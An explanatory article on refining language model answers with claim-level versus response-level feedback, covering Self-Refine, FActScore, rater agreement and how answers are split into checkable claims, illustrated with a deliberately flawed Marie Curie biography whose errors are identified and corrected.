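# Claim-level and response-level refinement of language model answers

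## Self-refinement, and why long answers mix true and false claims

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers often contain factual errors, which researchers call hallucinations, that read as fluently as the true statements around them. Some methods reduce these errors by revising the answer without changing the model. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, gets feedback on it (often its own) and uses that feedback to rewrite the answer, sometimes several times.

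Response-level feedback is one verdict, score or comment on the whole answer. Claim-level feedback gives a separate verdict on each statement that a reader could check by itself. Several research groups expect claim-level feedback to correct errors better, because a long answer can be mostly right but wrong in a few places. They apply the same idea in training, where the feedback changes the model and not just one answer.

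### The loop of answer, feedback and rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its first well-known form. A single model $M$ does all the work under three different prompts: one for writing the answer, one for criticising it and one for rewriting it. If $x$ is the user's question, $y_t$ the answer after $t$ rewrites, $fb_t$ the feedback on that answer, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end, the loop is

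$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \| x)$$
$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \| x \| y_t)$$
$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$$

The rewriting prompt includes every earlier draft and criticism so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

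They tested the method with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimisation and school mathematics, and report an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single pass. The gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but the mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty in mathematics was finding the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics answers. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

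A hand check of 35 failed refinements in code and mathematics also traced most of the failures to the feedback rather than the rewriting. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model rewrote the answer badly.

Madaan and colleagues also varied how detailed the feedback was. Their normal prompt asks for feedback that proposes a concrete action and names the phrases to change. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, replacing this feedback with generic advice cut the score from 43.2 to 31.2, and removing feedback altogether cut it to 0. On code optimisation, the scores were 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none. Detail helped, but how much depended heavily on the task, and none of the seven tasks measured whether a long factual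 answer was true.

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as one of the methods that use extra computation when the model answers, without further training.

### Claims, labels and the fact score

A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. Papers also call it an atomic fact, an atomic unit or an atom. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for correcting long answers, defines it as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Splitting an answer into claims is called decomposition, and researchers usually prompt a language model to do it.

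Take an invented answer to the question "Who was Marie Curie?":

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She named the element polonium after Poland. Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in physics. Curie died in 1944.

It contains eight claims, six true and two false.

| | Claim | True or false |
|---|---|---|
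| 1 | Curie was born in Warsaw | True |
| 2 | She was born in 1867 | True |
| 3 | She shared the 1903 physics Nobel | True |
| 4 | She won the 1911 chemistry Nobel | True |
| 5 | She named polonium after Poland | True |
| 6 | Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel | True |
| 7 | Irène's prize was in physics | False: it was in chemistry |
| 8 | Curie died in 1944 | False: she died in 1934 |

An answer like this, which contains both true and false claims, is a mixed answer. A single sentence can also be mixed. The sentence about Irène contains a true claim and a false one, so even a verdict on each sentence would be too coarse.

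The verifier is the model or program that checks each claim against evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. It labels a claim "Supports" if the evidence backs it, "Refutes" if the evidence contradicts it, or "Not Enough Information" if it finds no evidence that settles the matter. A claim with the last label may still be true or false.

The fact score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims that the verifier could check. With $S$ supported and $R$ refuted claims,

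$$\text{fact score} = \frac{S}{S+R}.$$

A perfect verifier with good evidence would give the Curie answer 6/8, or 0.75. If the verifier finds no passage about the naming of polonium, that claim drops out and the score becomes 5/7, about 0.71. The measure that *FactCorrector* calls factual precision divides by all claims instead, so an uncheckable claim counts against the answer, and the same verdicts give 5/8, about 0.63. This difference matters when comparing results, because a rewrite that replaces a false date with something too vague to check raises the fact score without giving the reader new information.

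### The argument in five steps

Chen, Gan and Purver (2026), in *Fine-Refine*, make the case for claim-level feedback in a few lines. Earlier refinement methods, they write, work on the response as a whole, and since one response may hold both correct and incorrect facts, the feedback is "noisy and inefficient". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Answers are often mixed.
2. Response-level feedback on a mixed answer does not reliably identify the claims that are wrong.
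3. A system can separate the claims and check them one by one more reliably than it can check the whole answer.
4. A reviser (the model that rewrites the answer using the feedback) can use the labels to fix the false claims and leave the true ones alone.
5. So claim-level refinement gives more accurate answers.

The first four steps are empirical, and step 5 depends on all of them. For example, if the verifier wrongly flags the claim that Curie was born in Warsaw, a reviser that follows the detailed feedback will introduce an error and make the answer worse. Chen and colleagues built a system based on this argument and compared it with Self-Refine in dialogue.

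Their description of Self-Refine as a response-level method is fair, though its feedback can be quite local because the prompt asks for specific phrases to change. But the loop doesn't require the model to judge each statement in the answer. A critic of the Curie answer could usefully comment on its abrupt style and name a sentence to change without checking the year of her death.

### How often answers are mixed

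Min and colleagues made step 1 measurable in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a long text into atomic facts and checks each one against an outside source. Its best-known test set asks for biographies. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a later paper on measuring factuality, describes 183 prompts about people sampled from Wikidata, with English Wikipedia as the reference. A biography with three false statements in forty scores 92.5%, rather than being judged right or wrong as a whole. The approach has since spread to answers about images. *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that check the statements in such an answer against the picture.

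Models have improved a great deal on these prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, covers the FActScore biographies and LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers about objects or concepts. A grading model listed the claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. The card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that gpt-5-thinking, answering from memory, got 3.7% of its claims wrong in the biographies and between 1% and 1.5% in LongFact. The biography figure for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, was 24.2%. With web access, the rates were 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

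These rates are per claim, but step 1 is about answers. OpenAI counted both for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, so that evidence is more useful here. The figures below are from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart in the card.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
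| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first two columns are not directly comparable, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate does not. They still give rough bounds on the share of answers with any error. For gpt-5-thinking, an average of 7.2 correct claims and an error rate of 4.5% imply about 7.5 claims per answer, of which 0.34 are wrong. The share is therefore between 4.8% (if every minor error is in an answer that also has a major one) and 34% (if no answer has more than one error). For o3, the same calculation gives 1.1 wrong claims per answer, so the share is at least 22% and could be far higher. The grader can also be wrong. People who judged the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time, though OpenAI found on inspection that the grader tended to catch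 more errors than they did.

In principle, averages like these could come from a few wholly false answers that contain all the errors, in which case hardly any answer would be mixed. Studies of individual answers make this implausible. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models about the same facts in separate short questions and in one longer question. Correct facts did cluster within the long answers, with accuracy rising from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row. Even then, the next fact had a 43% chance of being wrong, and an answer with four correct facts and one false one is the kind that step 1 describes.

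Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid fallible graders by using synthetic tasks with a single right output, such as multiplying matrices, so that a program can mark every entry. Across more than 50 models, they found that early mistakes make later ones more likely, and that accuracy also falls, within limits, as the answer gets longer. Multiplying matrices is very different from writing biographies, so these results are better evidence of how errors spread than of how common they are in ordinary answers.

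Length matters in a simpler way too. If each claim has a chance $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one error is 8% for an answer of eight claims and 33% for an answer of forty. Errors cluster, so the real numbers are somewhat lower, but longer answers are still more likely to contain an error, and OpenAI's later measurements show this. When it announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI noted that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response because most responses contain many claims. The news site Aigazine gives the figures for that model as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers with a major error. (It also gives 1.1% and 7.3% for gpt-5-thinking, whereas the August card gives 4.5% and 4.8%, so these rates can be compared only within one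 set of measurements.) OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has the clearest case. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

On flagged conversations of this sort, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors than for GPT-5.5, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further, substantial drop. OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in normal use, so neither card gives a rate of mixed answers for everyday questions.

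Hallucination rates depend as much on the subject as on the model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five domains, including law and finance, when it can browse. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 deliberately hard conversations on legal, research, medical and coding questions, found that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in 60% without.

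Step 1 therefore holds, but "often" needs a condition. Mixed answers are common when the answer is long, the subject is obscure, or the model is small or lacks search. When a strong model with web access answers everyday questions, most of its answers probably contain no false claims. Refining such an answer cannot make it more accurate, and could make it less accurate if the verifier mistakenly flags a true claim.

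Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrongly on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, while only 1% to 4% of the claims in its long answers from memory were wrong. The gap probably comes from the choice of questions. On SimpleQA, the model must supply a particular fact, while a model writing a biography can leave out what it does not know. When the facts are held constant, as in the 2025 comparison of short and long questions, almost all models do slightly better on the short ones.

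The same caution applies to the "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. It is the share of a model's failures in which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, but it is easy to misread as a share of all replies. The newsletter karozieminski explains that GPT-5.5's rate of 86% covers only the replies that were not correct. The model got 57% of the questions right, so it gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all the questions. GPT-5.5 therefore usually guessed when it did not know. But a reply to a short question usually makes one claim, which is right or wrong as a whole, so these tests do not measure how many true and false claims a long answer contains.

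## What makes feedback on a whole answer noisy

Step 2 of the argument is that response-level feedback on a mixed answer does not reliably identify which claims are wrong. Chen and colleagues call such feedback noisy without defining the word, which can mean at least three things. The feedback may not show where the errors are. A system may wrongly apply a verdict on the whole answer to every part of it. Or people who judge whole answers may disagree, so that the verdict depends on who gives it.

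### Feedback without a location

Suppose that the only feedback on the Curie answer is its score, 6 out of 8. The score is exactly right, but it doesn't help the reviser much, because any two of the eight claims could be the false ones. There are

$$\binom{8}{2} = 28$$

such pairs. If all of them are equally likely, picking out the right pair takes $\log_2 28 \approx 4.8$ bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A list of eight labels supplies those bits and the score does not.

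Suppose an answer contains eight claims, two of them false. A reviser that has only feedback on the whole answer would have to guess which ones to rewrite. If it picked two at random, it would choose both false claims 1 time in 28 and neither of them 15 times in 28. On average, it would rewrite 0.5 false claims and 1.5 true ones.

If $k$ of an answer's $n$ claims are false, the score leaves $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits of uncertainty about which ones, and this grows quickly with the answer's length. A biography with three false claims out of forty has 9,880 possible sets of errors, or 13.3 bits of uncertainty.

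A pass/fail verdict leaves out even the number of errors. Take the strict rule that an answer fails if any claim in it is false, and suppose that each claim is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The share of eight-claim answers that pass is then

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

The rule rejects the other 57% of answers, most of which are nearly right. About 67% of the rejected answers contain exactly one false claim and another 26% contain two, but the rule rejects them just as it rejects an answer with eight.

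Some researchers discard the location of errors on purpose. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses answers from *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus in which people marked the exact words that the supplied documents contradict or fail to support. It counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage, a rule that, as the paper states, ignores the type and severity of each error. By this measure, the hallucination rate is 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. These rates are enough to compare the two models, but a reviser would need the marked words to correct an answer.

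The missing locations are worth at most 4.8 bits, because a real reviser is a language model that has already learned facts in training. If those facts include Curie's death in 1934, it may find that error from the score alone, or with no feedback. Even a bare verdict can help by prompting the model to recheck its answer, as it did in the mathematics tests of Madaan and colleagues.

### A verdict applied to every part

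"This answer is bad" is a fair comment on the Curie answer if it means that the answer contains errors, but a system that takes it to mean that every claim is bad mislabels six of the eight claims. Wrong labels are worse than feedback that doesn't locate the errors, because a reviser that acts on them will try to replace true claims, including Curie's birthplace and both of her Nobel Prizes. More generally, if claims are true with probability 0.9, as above, the average rejected answer has 1.4 false claims out of eight, so about 82% of the claims in rejected answers are true.

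Researchers sometimes create labels this way when they lack finer ones. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a method for detecting hallucinations in individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One of its two datasets has labels only for sentences, so every token in a hallucinated sentence is marked as hallucinated. Under that rule, every token in "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in physics" would be marked as hallucinated, although only the last word is wrong.

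Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) did something similar with whole answers. They built HaluQuestQA, a set of 698 questions with answers by people and by GPT-4, in which experts marked the errors. They then trained a model on it to label each sentence of an answer as complete or incomplete. Where an expert had called an entire answer incomplete, they copied that label and the expert's explanation onto every sentence. This is easier to defend than copying the label "false", since an omission has no obvious location, but the copied labels don't show where the missing information belongs.

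A reviser can avoid this problem by reading the comment correctly. The problem is harder to avoid in training, where a single reward for an answer usually affects every word in it.

### Disagreement between judges

Two people could agree on which of the eight claims about Curie are true and still rate the answer differently. One might give it four points out of five because most of it is right, while the other might give it two because a short biography should get the year of death right. A rating of the whole answer depends both on which claims are true and on how much the rater thinks each one matters. Raters who judge one claim at a time don't have to weigh the claims against each other, so they should agree more often.

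In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries. They surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 had people evaluate the summaries. Of those 44, 37 asked for a judgement of the whole summary and six asked about smaller units. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the raters agreed.

One study measured the faithfulness of 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, meaning whether the source supports what the summary states. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. Three raters also marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. On a common 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause-based scores. For the stories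 alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

Some of this fall is arithmetic, because averaging many yes-or-no marks shrinks the spread even if the marks are careless. Imagine raters who toss a coin for every clause of a 25-clause summary. Their scores would have a standard deviation of only

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} = 10$$

points, which is already below 14.0. A small spread in the scores therefore does not show that the verdicts on single clauses are reliable, and a reviser needs those verdicts rather than their average.

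Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement clause by clause. All three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses in summaries of stories and 74% in summaries of articles, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. This is good evidence that people can judge clauses consistently, but weaker evidence that they judge clauses more consistently than whole summaries, because the two methods used different raters and scales.

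Most other studies report a coefficient that corrects for lucky agreement. If $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance, the family of measures called kappa has the form

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, has the same reading.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, split reference summaries of news articles into short facts and asked crowd workers whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. Alpha was 0.75 for these judgments. When workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the instructions. Averaging cannot explain the difference, because the 0.75 was measured on single facts.

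Personal taste seems to have been part of the problem with the whole-summary ratings. Across the 12 systems tested, ratings by workers who had not seen the article had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings by workers who had, and both groups favoured longer summaries. However, the fact-matching task measures whether a summary covers the important content, not whether it is true. Finding a fact in a short text is also easier than checking whether that fact is true.

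Studies of translation and question answering also find disagreement over whole outputs. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports lower agreement on one score per document than on averaged scores for its segments, though the caution about averaging applies here too. When Sachdeva and colleagues asked specialists to choose between a human answer and a GPT-4 answer, agreement (alpha) averaged only 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

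*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary chatbot use. It collected 300 answers to real patients' questions, written by physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and hired six physicians to rate them. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and, in separate sessions, up to six of its sentences. Because the same people used the same rating scale for both, the comparison is cleaner than the one in *LongEval*. The table gives kappa for each question the raters considered. The last column uses the sentence ratings combined into one verdict per answer. A single incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant, and likewise for risks.

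| | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Agreement on correctness rose, as expected from step 2, but the high agreement may reflect how rare errors were rather than how well the physicians spotted them. Nearly every sentence in this study passed, with average correctness ratings between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. With three possible labels, this version of kappa sets chance agreement at one in three, however often raters use each label. Two raters who each marked a random 97% of sentences correct would therefore agree on 94% of all sentences and reach a kappa of 0.91.

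Other versions of kappa can understate agreement. *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, reports a low Fleiss' kappa for one criterion even though almost all annotators answered yes.

The same physicians gave answers written by other physicians an average of 0.78 for correctness when they rated each answer whole, but 0.99 when they rated it sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked them down on correctness for being short. A reviser given the lower rating would look for errors that were not there.

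The result for relevance was the opposite. A sentence of background may be relevant only because of the sentence after it, so raters who judge it alone have less to go on. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, show a related limit of judging by parts. They assembled Korean translations from the output of several systems, so that terms and levels of politeness could change from one sentence to the next. Ten professional translators scored these documents segment by segment, with the full text in view, and gave them an average of 86.9 points out of 100, compared with 86.1 for coherent documents. Yet when asked which of two passages read as the work of a single translator, raters chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time. People could notice the inconsistency, but they had no way to record it when scoring individual segments.

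Claim-level feedback has the same gap. An account of Marie Curie that never mentions radioactivity could score 8 out of 8.

People can agree less about smaller units than about whole answers. In *RAGTruth*, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses but on only 78.8% of the marked passages. These percentages are not corrected for chance, but the gap makes sense, because two people can agree that an answer contains an error and disagree about which words are wrong. "Is anything here unsupported?" is a definite question, even about a long answer. The low agreement in the other studies may come as much from vague rating scales as from the amount of text.

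Labels for small units are noisy too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that single annotators labelled sentences with about 77% accuracy after two rounds of training, and that accuracy was 89% where two annotators agreed. If mistakes are independent, an annotator with 77% accuracy who labels eight claims will get all eight right 12% of the time.

Most of these studies also gave raters units prepared in advance. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, found that both people and models differ substantially in how many facts they extract from a text and how finely they split it. Agreement would probably be lower if each rater also had to split the text.

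In self-refinement, the judge is usually a model. Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that rating single sentences brought it closer to the physicians on correctness, but combining those ratings into one verdict per answer made agreement worse on all three questions. The human studies therefore support claim-level feedback on factual matters, but they don't show that a model gains as much from it.

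### What a written critique can report

A critic could read the whole Curie answer and write, "Irène's prize was in chemistry, and Curie died in 1934." This comment supplies all 4.8 missing bits and the corrections. It is response-level feedback in that the critic gives one comment on the whole answer, but it is not coarse.

The objection shows that "response-level" runs together three separate choices:

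- the unit checked, meaning the piece of text that the critic compares with the evidence
- the unit reported, meaning the piece of text that each verdict or comment is about
- the unit edited, meaning the piece of text that the reviser rewrites

A system can choose a different size for each.

| Feedback | Unit checked | Unit reported | Unit edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact score given to a reviser | Claim | Whole answer | Whole answer |
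| Self-Refine | Whole answer | Phrases to change | Whole answer |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Whole answer | Sentence | Whole answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Claim | Claim | Whole answer |

To compute a fact score, the verifier checks every claim, and the system loses the location of the errors only when it reduces the labels to one number. Self-Refine instead evaluates the answer as a whole but prompts for feedback that points to specific phrases. Chen and colleagues' system differs from Self-Refine in both the unit it checks and the unit it reports, so if it does better, the reason could be more careful checking, more precise reporting or both.

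Step 2 therefore holds for scores, pass/fail verdicts and vague comments such as "some facts need checking". Even when accurate, these do not identify which claims are false in an answer that mixes true and false ones. For a critique that names particular errors, whether step 2 holds depends on how often the critic names the right ones, which has to be measured.

Feedback models often point to the wrong part of an answer, as they did in a third of the failed refinements that Madaan and colleagues checked by hand. The feedback model of Sachdeva and colleagues reads a whole answer and reports on each sentence. In 37% of cases it picked exactly the sentences that experts had marked as incomplete, in 24% it picked a neighbouring sentence, and in 39% an unrelated one. GPT-3.5, without special training, picked exactly the right sentences in 25% of cases. The figures from Sachdeva and colleagues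 concern omissions, which are hard to assign to a particular sentence, so feedback models may locate false statements more accurately.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two ways of checking more directly. Each judge was a language model that received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Zhang used one prompt to have the judge split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference, and another to have it assess the candidate as a whole and list any unsupported or missing points.

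On TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates were mostly common misconceptions, the claim-splitting judges were right 96% to 98% of the time and the whole-answer judges 93% to 97%. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models.

The result reversed on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. The flawed candidates gave only half of the reference's answers, and the whole-answer judges were more accurate by 7 to 16 percentage points. A judge that checks only the claims in a candidate does not check for missing ones. Splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the candidate covered each one worked better than either method. The result also depended on how complete an answer had to be. When Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates less strictly, the claim-splitting judges were more accurate.

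Zhang's results suggest that a capable judge given the correct answer gains only a little from checking claims separately when the flaw in the answer it is judging is a false statement. But the test did not use answers deliberately written to mix true and false claims, and Zhang scored only the final label, not the points that the judges listed. The whole-answer judges may also have checked the claims one by one, because, as Zhang notes, an instruction not to split the answer limits what the model writes but not what it computes.

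The best remaining argument for claim-level feedback over a good critique is that it covers every claim. If a critique of the Curie answer mentions only the year of her death, the reviser cannot tell whether the critic checked Irène's prize and thought it correct or never checked it. A label for every claim, even "Not Enough Information", removes that doubt. Asking the critic to quote and judge every statement would have the same benefit, but that is also claim-level feedback.

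These problems don't arise when an answer has only one claim. If the whole answer is "Curie was born in Warsaw", a pass/fail verdict on the answer is also a verdict on the claim. Any error is already located, there are no other claims to mislabel, and claim-level and response-level judges evaluate the same thing. Krishna and colleagues make a similar point about XSum, a dataset whose summaries average 24 words. Such a summary has only two or three clauses, so rating it whole is not very different from rating its parts. If an answer has two claims and one is false, a score of 1 out of 2 leaves only one bit unknown, which is which claim is false, and a reviser that guesses will pick the right one half the time.

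## How an answer is split into checkable claims

Step 3 of the argument assumes that a system can separate an answer into a list of claims, and that checking them one by one gives better verdicts than checking the answer whole. The separation matters first because the verifier checks only the claims on the list. If the list omits the incorrect year given for Curie's death, even a perfect verifier will miss that error.

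### Sentences, claims, triples and marked spans

The table shows four units that a system could use on the Curie answer, and what a perfect verifier would flag with each.

| Unit | Number in the answer | What the verifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 5 | "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in physics"; "Curie died in 1944" |
| Claim | 8 | Irène's prize was in physics; Curie died in 1944 |
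| Triple | 8 | (Irène, won, Nobel Prize in physics); (Marie Curie, died in, 1944) |
| Marked span | 2 | "physics"; "1944" |

Sentences are easy to separate and keep most of their context, but a single verdict is too coarse for a sentence that mixes true and false claims, such as the one about Irène.

A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model to list the people and things in a text, find all the expressions that refer to each one, and state how they are related. The format suits facts with two participants. "Curie named polonium after Poland" has three, so one must go into the relation, as in (Marie Curie, named after Poland, polonium). The *GraphEval* prompt allows this, and one of its examples uses a whole comparison of coronavirus cases as the relation between "Italy" and "China". Such a triple is a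 claim in another format. The triple about Irène in the table also combines claims 6 and 7, so flagging it doesn't show whether she won a Nobel at all.

A marked span is the most precise guide to what needs editing. But a list of spans, like a critique, leaves out the statements that passed. Some errors also have no definite location. If the answer had swapped the years of Curie's two prizes, an annotator could mark either the years or the subjects.

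Most of the systems in this literature use claims, which are smaller than sentences but still complete statements that a verifier can look up.

### From a prompt to a list of claims

The decomposition prompt usually includes a few worked examples. Chen and colleagues keep a collection of handwritten examples and add to each prompt the two that best match the wording of the response. Their system produced 8.22 claims per response on average.

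Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, divide the job into stages in a system called Claimify:

1. Ordinary software splits the answer into sentences, and Claimify attaches the question and some neighbouring sentences to each as context.
2. A model removes whatever nobody could check. From "The inspiring Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", it should keep only the birthplace.
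3. The model looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or a sentence with two possible readings. If the context settles the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
4. The model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone, and puts any words that it inferred from the context in brackets.

After these stages, "She named the element polonium after Poland" should read "Marie Curie named the element polonium after Poland".

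It is still unclear how small a claim should be. Chen and colleagues define their unit as one "that cannot be decomposed further", but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no clear endpoint. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and the claim about California contains the claim that California exists. A date can be treated as one claim or as separate claims about the day, month and year. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) note in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that a model may be unsure of the exact day Amelia Earhart was born but confident of the month or the year.

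Different prompts give very different lists of claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier work in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), three published prompts applied to the same set of Bing Chat answers produced averages of 18, 23 and 58 claims per answer.

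These differences change the fact score. Suppose that a decomposition of the Curie answer also lists "Marie Curie had a daughter", "Polonium is an element" and "Irène was Marie Curie's daughter". All three are true, so the score rises from 6/8 (0.75) to 9/11 (0.82), although the answer is the same. Two fact scores are comparable only if the same method produced both lists of claims.

### Making each claim stand alone

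The claim "She was born in 1867" cannot be checked on its own because it does not identify the person. Systems therefore rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer, a step researchers call decontextualisation.

Replacing a pronoun with a name doesn't always make clear who a claim is about. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, one claim is that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The answer is about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, but "Ann Jansson won a medal" could match evidence about someone else of that name. The claim needs the words "the Swedish footballer". It doesn't need her date of birth and club, which the verifier would also have to find evidence for.

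Gunjal and Durrett turn this balance into a rule. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of rewrites that make the meaning of a claim unambiguous, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support rewrite $m$, the best rewrite is

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|.$$

In other words, the rewrite should add the details that the most sources are likely to mention.

Researchers tested several ways of rewriting 726 claims from biographies of people who share their names with others. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for the original claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% after rewriting. On the claims that people had labelled unsupported, accuracy rose from 22.4% to at most 38.8%, so the verifier still accepted most of them. The shared names were chosen to make the test hard, and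 more distinctive names would cause less confusion.

Gunjal and Durrett measured the opposite error, in which a rewrite adds too much detail to a claim. They took claims from ChatGPT answers and generated evidence that supported the original claim but not the added detail. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a named compilation album, which fails if the evidence doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. After a manual check, they found harmful additions of this kind in 1.7% of claims with a cautious prompt and 9.6% with a simpler one. If such additions are independent, about 13% of eight-claim answers contain at least one with the cautious prompt, and about 55% with the simpler one.

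Mixed answers carry a further risk because the context added to a claim comes from the answer itself and can include its errors. If a model rewrites the first Curie claim as "Marie Curie (1867–1944) was born in Warsaw", it copies the false year of death into a true claim. The verifier would correctly reject the rewritten claim, but the rejection would wrongly indicate to the reviser that Curie's birthplace is an error.

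Metropolitansky and Larson measure missing context by its effect on a claim's verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Some of these differences may come from the separate searches rather than the missing context.

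### Claims that depend on each other

Separate labels are easiest to interpret when each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Claim 7 in the Curie answer, "Irène's prize was in physics", presupposes claim 6, that she won a prize. Suppose the answer had named Ève, Curie's other daughter, who never won a Nobel. Claim 6 would then be false, and claim 7 would describe a prize that doesn't exist. A verifier could reasonably label claim 7 "Refutes", giving a fact score of 5/8, or "Not Enough Information", giving 5/7. A reviser that dealt only with claim 7 might change physics to chemistry and leave in the false claim that Ève won a prize.

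Writing claim 7 as "Irène won a Nobel Prize in physics" removes the presupposition. The new claim implies claim 6, so the list still needs claim 6 as a separate entry. If the verifier supports claim 6 and refutes claim 7, the reviser can identify that only the prize's field is wrong.

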